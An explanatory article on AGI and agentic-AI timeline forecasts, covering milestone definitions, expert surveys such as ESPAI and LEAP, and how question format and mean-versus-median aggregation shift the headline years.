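# When will agentic AI and AGI arrive? Expert surveys, company roadmaps and why the forecast dates cluster

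## What counts as agentic AI or AGI, and what does a forecast date mean?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence systems will reach a given level of ability. Since 2025, most of the attention has gone to two levels, agentic AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Agentic AI means systems (agents) that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little human direction. AGI usually means AI that performs most economically valuable mental work at or above human level. AI researchers, specialist forecasters, users of public prediction websites and the companies that build the systems all publish forecasts, which range from "it exists already" to "never".

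Two forecasts from 2026 show why the answers are hard to compare. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his even-odds date to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In June, the median expert's date in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was 2050. That figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys repeatedly.

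The two dates are 22 years apart, but they refer to different milestones, so both forecasts could come true. Kokotajlo's date is for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That milestone covers one occupation in a handful of firms. The LEAP experts' date is for a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what the human labour costs.

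Matching the milestones does not close the gap. Kokotajlo also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than the panel's on skill, if not on price. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for this milestone as 2030. About twenty years of the difference therefore remain, and they come from disagreement about the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, likewise finds that definitions explain some of the disagreement across the field, but that much remains among people who share definitions and data.

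### Agents, by degree

An ordinary chatbot waits for the next instruction. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) describes an agent as a system that carries out multistep tasks, uses tools and makes decisions along the way. That covers both a program that books a train ticket and one that runs a software project for a week, so the date when agents "arrive" depends on how long the tasks must be, how often the agent must succeed and how closely a person watches it.

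The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, combines task length and reliability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, and it depends heavily on that rate. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the longest horizon in April 2026 was only 1.5 hours, the figure the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel as a starting point. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May.

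The LEAP experts' median date for eight-hour software tasks at 80% success was 2030. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, people selected for an accurate record on earlier forecasting questions, and 2037 for the general public. In the same few weeks, the same experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, so changing the milestone moved their forecast by twenty years.

Supervision is harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues describe the far end of the scale as autonomous goal-pursuit, in which a system formulates and pursues complex goals across many fields without a person specifying the methods. They point out that a system could lack this autonomy but still excel at most mental work, and so count as AGI under an economic definition. Agentic AI is therefore not simply an early stage of AGI, because a narrow system can be highly agentic and a very capable one might act only when asked.

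### AGI and its stricter relatives

The largest surveys of AI researchers avoid the term AGI. AI Impacts, a research group that has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016, uses two other milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both exclude jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

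| Milestone | How much work | Physical work too? | Possible, or actually in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Enough software engineering that an AI company would sooner lose its engineers | No | In use at the company |
| AGI, usual wording | "Most" economically valuable work | Usually not | Possible |
| AGI, LEAP wording | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | On sale, within a cost limit |
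| HLMI | Every task | Yes | Possible |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Yes | Possible |

If a definition of AGI requires AI to do "every" task rather than "most" tasks, the hardest remaining task sets the date. Ord makes this complaint about a common forecasting target, AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The forecaster ends up estimating how hard the last 1% is, perhaps because the law requires a responsible human there, and that has little to do with what anyone wanted to know. "Most" avoids this problem but is vague, since nobody has settled which tasks count. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI by the full range of human cognitive abilities instead of a share of the economy. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity.

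Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could mark that right or wrong. The question is fair, since Benaich does mark his own predictions and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous year.

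Including physical work in the definition pushes forecast dates later. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, researchers' combined forecast was that a machine able to install the electrical wiring in a new home was 17 years away. HLMI as worded includes that job, while the LEAP definition leaves it out.

People can read the same definition in different ways. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers in the newest ESPAI round put even odds on HLMI by 2042 but on FAOL only by 2098. The dates should be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier rounds and say they do not know what causes it. Respondents may think of robots when they read "occupation" and of desk work when they read "task". Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption.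 Some respondents may also have answered about adoption, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

The review by Sarma and colleagues, which language models largely drafted and people then checked, makes that last mistake. Its summary describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but the survey question has no such requirement.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

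The same RAND review separates three events that a forecast date can refer to: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is in wide use across products and workflows; and when it begins to measurably change productivity, labour markets or national security. AI researchers mostly forecast the first and economists the third, so an AI researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right.

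The length of the gaps between those moments is disputed. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months), and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But a company may lengthen a gap by keeping its best system to itself for legal or strategic reasons.

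A little evidence suggests that, at least on jobs, Anthropic's staff and the American public differ more over what AI will be able to do than over what would follow from it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, compared the two groups in *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. But in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong.

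### One year, many probabilities

A forecast date such as 2040 summarises a curve showing the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each year. Survey organisers usually collect pairs of years and probabilities from each person and fit the curve through them (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. Her median year is 2040, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after 2040 as by then. She sees only a 2–3% chance that it will arrive in 2040 itself. For a group, "median" often refers instead to the middle answer when everyone's years are put in order. LEAP's 2050 is a median of this kind.

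Her forecast is also skewed towards later years. She spreads 40 percentage points over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, about 3.6 points a year, and another 40 over the 40 years from 2040 to 2080, one point a year. The last 10% lies beyond 2080 and includes "never". Nearly all serious forecasts are skewed this way, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now and has no latest possible date. The AI Futures Project gave a further reason in reply to a reader: computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed covers more calendar years.

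Because of the lean, the most likely single year comes well before the median. If the invented forecaster's curve is a lognormal, a common choice for waiting times, it peaks around 2030, even though she thinks AGI is very unlikely to have arrived by then. Her median will also drift even if she doesn't change her mind. If 2029 passes with no AGI, she removes the 10% she had placed there, and the median of the remaining probability is about two years later, in 2042.

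Several newspapers have confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. *AI 2027* described a year that its authors thought especially likely, but when they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028. By January 2026 his median had moved to the end of 2030. The newspapers compared the old most likely year with new medians, and so overstated how far the forecasts had moved back. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) tried to clear up the confusion. Ord thinks the trouble starts with naming a year at all, since most people take it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

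A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met. For example, the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that condition an 80% chance, so on these figures the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

### Unsure, or in disagreement

A wide range of forecast years can reflect one person's uncertainty or the spread of views among many people. Kokotajlo, whom the press treats as the voice of short timelines, was himself uncertain. According to Ord, his 80% range for expert-level AI ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. To see the spread among researchers, consider a poll of 103 of them by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. It gave them all one definition of AGI, roughly a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. According to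 Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% said that nobody can build it. This was a small online poll, and the percentages deserve little weight, but the researchers clearly disagreed even when given the same definition.

The distinction matters because averaging hides it. Ten people who are each certain of a different year can produce the same average curve as ten people who are each unsure across the whole range. At least nine people in the first group must be wrong, while it's possible that no one in the second is.

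People can also expect similar AI progress over the next few years and still forecast AGI dates that are decades apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think high scores on AI tests reveal about the distance to human-level AI.

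### Where the dates come from

Forecast dates come from several kinds of source. In surveys such as ESPAI, many researchers answer the same questions. They know the technology but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, have no particular training in forecasting. Panels such as LEAP collect repeated forecasts from selected people, while public platforms such as Metaculus collect them from anyone who signs up. A public platform needs questions that somebody can later settle, which narrows the target. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this also makes the dates earlier. Trend models extend a measured quantity, such as the time horizon or computing power, until it crosses a threshold that the modeller chose to represent the milestone.

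Company statements include roadmaps, in which a firm says what it aims or expects to build by a given date, so one sentence can be both a plan and a prediction. Individual opinion covers everyone who simply names a number. The two can be hard to tell apart. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. A reader may take that as a personal view or as a signal from the company. Hassabis, at the same company, said "two to three years" in October without giving a probability, so his forecast is harder to score than Legg's.

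Kokotajlo's dates, such as his mid-2028 median, are also partly calculation and partly judgement. He and his colleagues start from a trend model and adjust its output for what they think it leaves out.

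## What do surveys of AI researchers say?

Much of what is known about AI researchers' expectations comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, reports the newest round. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) by 2042, and every occupation (FAOL) by 2098. The researchers answered in December 2024, 21 months before the results were published and a year before METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, was still promising the results "soon" in the organization's *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

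AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be an error because 2,778 people answered its 2023 round.

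The questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, which makes the rounds comparable.

| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | about 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The two HLMI dates for 2022, 2059 and 2060, come from the same survey answers. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported a wait of 37 years and counted from 2022 to get 2059. The later journal paper by Grace and colleagues also gives 37 years but prints 2060. Neither explains the difference, which is probably due to rounding. The survey ran in the middle of 2022, so a wait of slightly more than 37 years would end around the start of 2060.

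The FAOL date from the 2016 survey also depends on the source. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on that survey, lists a median answer of 100 years, which would mean 2116. The table's 2136 is the combined forecast, which can differ from the median answer.

### The jump in 2023

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between 2016 and 2022. In the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier.

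Neither chance nor a change in the sample explains the jump. Grace and colleagues tested the HLMI shift among respondents who received one of the two question formats, and found that a difference that large would arise by chance about once in ten thousand times. They also expanded the survey from two venues to six, which could have brought in people with different views. But researchers from the original two venues, who made up 58% of the 2023 respondents, held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

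Forecasts of concrete tasks moved far less. Respondents in both years estimated when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. On average the dates moved one year earlier, but 11 of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks also included in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds. The dates also moved later for three of the four occupations in the survey (truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson) and earlier only for AI researcher.

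Some of this delay is automatic, because a task expected by 2021 but still undone in 2023 has to be given a later date. Even so, researchers moved their forecast for the end point from 2060 to 2047 while keeping the dates for most of the steps towards it about the same or pushing them later. This looks more like a change in general outlook than the sum of many revised technical forecasts.

In the 2023 round, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. The HLMI date was two years earlier than in the previous round.

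In the 2023 round of ESPAI, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system could build a payment-processing website from scratch without human help, and at least the same chance that one could fine-tune an open-source language model unaided. These are the survey's nearest milestones to the arrival of agents, which it has no direct question about. The same list included finding and patching a security flaw and replicating a machine-learning paper.

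"Feasible" here means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. The 2028 date is therefore an estimate of when a leading company could produce the capability, and customers might wait longer for a product. Each task received only about 250 estimates, because AI Impacts gave each respondent four of the 39 tasks.

### Every task by 2042, every job by 2098

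The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) the weirdest part of the 2023 results. Taken literally, the dates imply that machines will outperform people at everything, including AI research, yet at least one occupation still won't be fully automatable two generations later.

The two questions went to randomly chosen groups of respondents (1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in 2023), so the gap must come from something about the questions rather than from differences between the groups.

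One possible explanation is the wording. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions make them. For instance, someone might think of a surgeon's job as including responsibility for the patient, in addition to operations and consultations.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the four occupations would be automated. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too, so they reached the FAOL question with a very hard job fresh in mind. No such questions preceded the HLMI question, although "every task" also includes the hardest one.

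A smaller survey suggests that the last few tasks to be automated can greatly affect the forecast date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years.

Only the HLMI question also included the condition that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question could allow for war, a collapse in funding or governments blocking the technology. Such obstacles may add years to the later dates, but they are unlikely to produce most of the gap. If they did, the gap should be proportionally small for the early dates and grow for the later ones, because a major war is much less likely in the next four years than at some point this century. In the 2023 answers, the gap was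 already large at the 10% dates, which were four years away for HLMI and fourteen for FAOL, or three and a half times as far. The 50% dates were 24 and 93 years away, nearly four times as far.

The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) shrank from about 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024 because both dates came closer by similar proportions. FAOL was a little under four times as far away as HLMI in 2022 and 2023, and slightly over four times in 2024. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that researchers are resolving the contradiction between the two forecasts.

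AI Impacts has a third estimate, which weakly supports the earlier date. In 2023 it asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it, and then extended that pace. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The support is weak because each answer covers only one area of AI, and machines can't do everything until the slowest area reaches human level.

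The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues describes HLMI as AI that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than the survey sets. A long gap between the two milestones would be unsurprising under that definition, so the review makes the gap in the survey's forecasts seem less puzzling than it is.

Grace and colleagues treat the gap as evidence against their respondents' accuracy. They argue that if a seemingly minor change in wording moves the date by decades, even the combined answer to any one question may be a poor guide. Press reports usually lead with the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two answers to nearly the same question.

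### Who answered

About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not reply, compared with 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2022. If those who didn't reply think differently from those who did, a larger sample won't correct the resulting bias.

Critics who worry that the survey's respondents were unrepresentative have mostly focused on its questions about human extinction. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who do not worry about AI risk were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly argued that the 2023 round may have leaned towards alarm. The objection could also apply to the forecast dates, since someone who worries about very powerful AI may well expect it sooner.

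Grace replies in the *FAQ* that the response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26% and a predicted rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, had a 4% response rate. ESPAI's rate is therefore no worse than those of similar surveys, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

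Her other replies are stronger, because they concern who took part and why:

- The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 and sent repeated reminders, which should bring in people with no special interest in the subject.
- Some critics thought that unconcerned researchers might quit on reaching the extinction questions. But 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 got to the end. (In 2022, only 73% finished, so the reply works less well for that round.)
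- Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts could not have made up much of the sample.
- Grace looked separately at people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such AI. Their median estimate of the extinction risk was 5%, the same as everyone's.

The last check covers the risk answers, not the dates. The most useful evidence on the dates is where researchers studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and they expected HLMI earlier. A sample with the right share of them would produce an earlier date, which is the opposite of what the critics suspect.

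AI Impacts, which organises the survey, has links to people who work on AI risk, and researchers who recognise its name might respond for that reason. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different affiliations and logos, and with none, and saw no systematic difference in response, though she admits this was not a careful experiment. Some also suspect that the survey serves its funders, who included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to respondents.

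All these replies mainly concern the 2023 round. The response rate fell by a third in 2024, which leaves more room for the same biases. AI Impacts did add a link that year for people to explain why they were declining. Twelve people used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

Another problem is that some researchers were never invited. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents staff at the frontier companies, which build the most advanced systems. AI Impacts finds respondents through their publications at the six venues, where those companies publish less and less.

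The people missing from these surveys probably expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth by automating its own development. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of the difference, but its direction fits what Anthropic's staff say about 2030.

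A rough calculation suggests that including company researchers would not move the date very far. In the 2023 forecast, the chance of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two percentage points a year. If company researchers should have made up a tenth of the sample, none of them took part, and all of them were certain that HLMI would arrive by the early 2040s, adding them would bring the 50% date forward by only about three years, to 2044. Their absence therefore explains little of the gap between ESPAI's date and the much earlier ones that company leaders give. Including them may not make the forecast more accurate either, because although they see unreleased systems, they also chose to work at firms that bet on rapid progress.

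### Older and newer polls

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on the best-known predecessor of ESPAI, a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Its purpose was to find out how opinion was distributed, at a time when some people expected machines to surpass humans within decades and others dismissed the idea as science fiction. Respondents expected less than 30 years to pass between HLMI and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. ESPAI's respondents were less sure in 2023. Their median answer gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within 30 years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that this would happen within two years.

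In late 2019, between ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 rounds, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked machine-learning researchers about AI able to do "every or almost every" task that people can do. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2060. This is almost the same date as in the two ESPAI rounds, although "almost every" is an easier target than "every". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against close comparison because the 2019 survey reworded many of the questions. Still, the similar dates suggest that expectations changed little between 2016 and 2022.

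Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, much more recently than any ESPAI round, and their dates were much earlier. According to Playtech, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The middle respondent is in the last group, so the median is around 2029 to 2031, more than ten years before ESPAI's date for HLMI.

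This doesn't mean that researchers have brought their forecasts forward by a decade since 2024. The Cybernews definition of AGI is much easier to meet than HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than human workers. The Cybernews participants also came from a broader population than ESPAI's, because they could qualify by publishing or contributing to AI preprints that hadn't been peer reviewed. The 22.3% amounts to 23 people, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

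In the same poll, 52.4% of the researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are enough, and 26.2% said that they might be. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% of the sample must have given this answer and also said that a breakthrough is needed. Some of these people may expect the breakthrough very soon, and others may have answered each question without thinking about the other.

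## How do thousands of survey answers become one year?

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 survey from three answers per respondent. In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced a second analysis of the same answers, by Tom Adamczewski, with a headline year of 2073. The 26-year difference comes entirely from how the two analyses processed the answers.

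### One respondent's three answers

Each respondent gives three pairs of numbers, each pairing a probability with a number of years. The survey randomly assigns about half the respondents to the fixed-probabilities format, in which they estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The rest get the fixed-years format, in which they estimate the chance of reaching a milestone within a given number of years, which for HLMI is 10, 20 and 40. Each person keeps the same format throughout.

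A hypothetical researcher given the fixed-probabilities format answers 5, 20 and 50 years, which were the median answers in 2023. The analysis needs a probability for every year, so Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve as closely as they could to each respondent's three answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with a long tail to the right. Each curve is defined by two numbers, its shape and its scale, which stretches it along the time axis. For this researcher, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years bring the curve within two percentage points of all three answers. The curve also gives probabilities for years she didn't name, such as a 58% chance of HLMI by 2047.

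The next step is to do this for all 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question and take the plain average of their probabilities for each year. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's chance of HLMI by year t, F₂(t) the second's, and so on up to n respondents, the survey's curve is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year F(t) reaches 50%. The invented researcher's own curve reaches 50% in 2043, while the average of everyone's curves does so in 2047.

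Fitting curves is more complicated than reporting the raw answers, but it lets analysts combine responses from the half of respondents who answered in years and the half who answered in percentages. It also lets them compare survey rounds, because "20 years from now" meant 2042 to people who took the survey in 2022 and 2043 to those who took it a year later.

### Asking for a year or for a percentage

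The two formats produce different curves, although they ask about the same belief and should produce similar ones. Adamczewski presents the raw HLMI answers from 2023, before any fitting or averaging. In the table below, the low and high answers are the 15th and 85th percentiles, which are 15% and 85% of the way through the answers when sorted from lowest to highest.

| What the survey asked for | Low answer | Median answer | High answer | Mean answer |
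|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |

When respondents were asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years. When the question instead asked for the chance after a given number of years, the median answer was only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. The median time to a 10% chance also doubled, from five years to ten.

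The twofold difference remains after fitting and averaging. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years (the fixed-probabilities format) and 34 years away for those who named percentages. The headline would have been 2040 if everyone had received the first format and 2057 if everyone had received the second. So 2047 depends on a sensible survey-design decision unrelated to AI, which was to give each format to about half the sample.

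The same thing happens with single occupations. For retail salespeople, the median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by then. Among respondents asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose a year after 2043. Grace and colleagues also saw this effect in 2016 and 2022.

The two question formats may produce different forecasts for a few reasons. The fixed-probabilities format asks for the year when the chance reaches 90%, which assumes that it will. Someone who doubts that can enter 0% in the other format but has to give an enormous number of years in this one. Some people evidently did, since the mean answer was 457,000 years. People with no settled view may also give a fairly small number whether the question asks for years or a percentage. A small number of years gives an early forecast, while a small percentage gives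 a late one. Sarma and colleagues list framing effects and anchoring (the tendency of answers to move towards numbers in the question) among the limits of expert surveys, and either could contribute to the difference.

Neither format is obviously right, which is presumably why the survey still uses both. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it kept every version in later rounds because earlier rounds had shown that framing affects the answers, and it advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Wording can matter even more on other subjects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking the question.

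The 17-year gap between formats is bigger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The formats don't explain away the shift, though, because both rounds used both. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years from the 2022 round with the formats combined. Comparing rounds is therefore safer than trusting the date from either one.

### Averaging people who disagree

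To combine the curves, Grace and colleagues use the mean, as in the formula above, while Adamczewski uses the median, the middle probability for each year. An example with five invented respondents shows the difference.

| Respondent | Chance by 2045 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% |
| B | 5% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 95% |
| D | 90% | 100% |
| E | 95% | 100% |
| **Mean** | 42.4% | 77% |
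| **Median** | 20% | 95% |

If we draw straight lines between the two years, the mean reaches 50% in about 2057 and the median in about 2067. The same answers can therefore give headline dates about ten years apart, depending on whether we use the mean or the median.

The mean is earlier because D and E gave such high probabilities. Together they supply 37 of the 42.4 percentage points for 2045. If E dropped from 95% to 60%, the mean would fall by seven points, but the median would not move, because C would still be in the middle. Extremely low answers affect the mean much less. If A decided that HLMI by 2045 was a hundred times less likely than she had thought, and went from 2% to 0.02%, the mean would fall by less than half a point.

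For later years the effect reverses. By 2100 most of the group is nearly certain, so the median is 95%, but the doubts of A and B keep the mean down to 77%. The two curves cross in about 2075. Adamczewski finds the same pattern in every milestone he checks. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, and it is steeper, with more of the probability concentrated in fewer years.

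The mean is easy to interpret as the probability you would hold if you picked a respondent at random and believed her. It also reflects the views of a confident minority, who may know something, but a few overconfident people can shift it a long way. The median is less affected by them, but it can be unstable when respondents are very divided, as they are on full automation of labour (FAOL). For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. The median will lie in or near whichever cluster is slightly larger, and a small change in the sample could move it to the other.

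Other methods do worse on these data. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would give a mean wait of 1,310 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. Some statisticians recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very small probabilities. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes that average zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

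Adamczewski could get around this by replacing very extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends on the cutoffs he chooses. The exercise also showed that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if every probability below 10% had been raised to 10% and every one above 90% lowered to 90%. He thinks this throws away a lot of information, especially as the survey asks people for their 10% and 90% years.

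He nonetheless rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low". He says he chose it only because it conveniently gives the same curve whether one takes it over probabilities or over years.

### How 2047 became 2073

Adamczewski changed several things at once, so the 26-year difference needs taking apart. The original results and his own look like this:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
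|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, using the mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, using the mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, using the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for FAOL comes from his summary table. Elsewhere he gives the original paper's date, 2116.)

Nearly all of the move to 2073 comes from combining the two questions. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps HLMI and FAOL separate, his methods and the original ones give very similar 50% years. Averaging the two original published curves with equal weight, and drawing straight lines between the known points, puts the 50% year at about 2080, so combining the questions would have pushed the date past 2070 even without the median.

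The median mainly affects the ends of the curve. The same rough averaging gives a 20% chance by about 2037, 11 years earlier than his 2048. It gives only about 65% by 2110, so its 80% date would be later still, whereas his is 2103. His 80% date is earlier than the one for HLMI alone, even though he added FAOL answers that run thousands of years out. This is possible because the median depends on how many pessimists there are, not on how late their dates are.

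The choice of curve has hardly any effect, which is surprising because the gamma distribution can distort an individual's answers. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's three points exactly but usually not all three. When the fit is poor, the curve tends to be close to two points and far from the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, overstating the odds by a factor of 777. Adamczewski attributes this to the measure of fit, which penalizes a gap of five percentage points near 99% no more than the same gap near 50%. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

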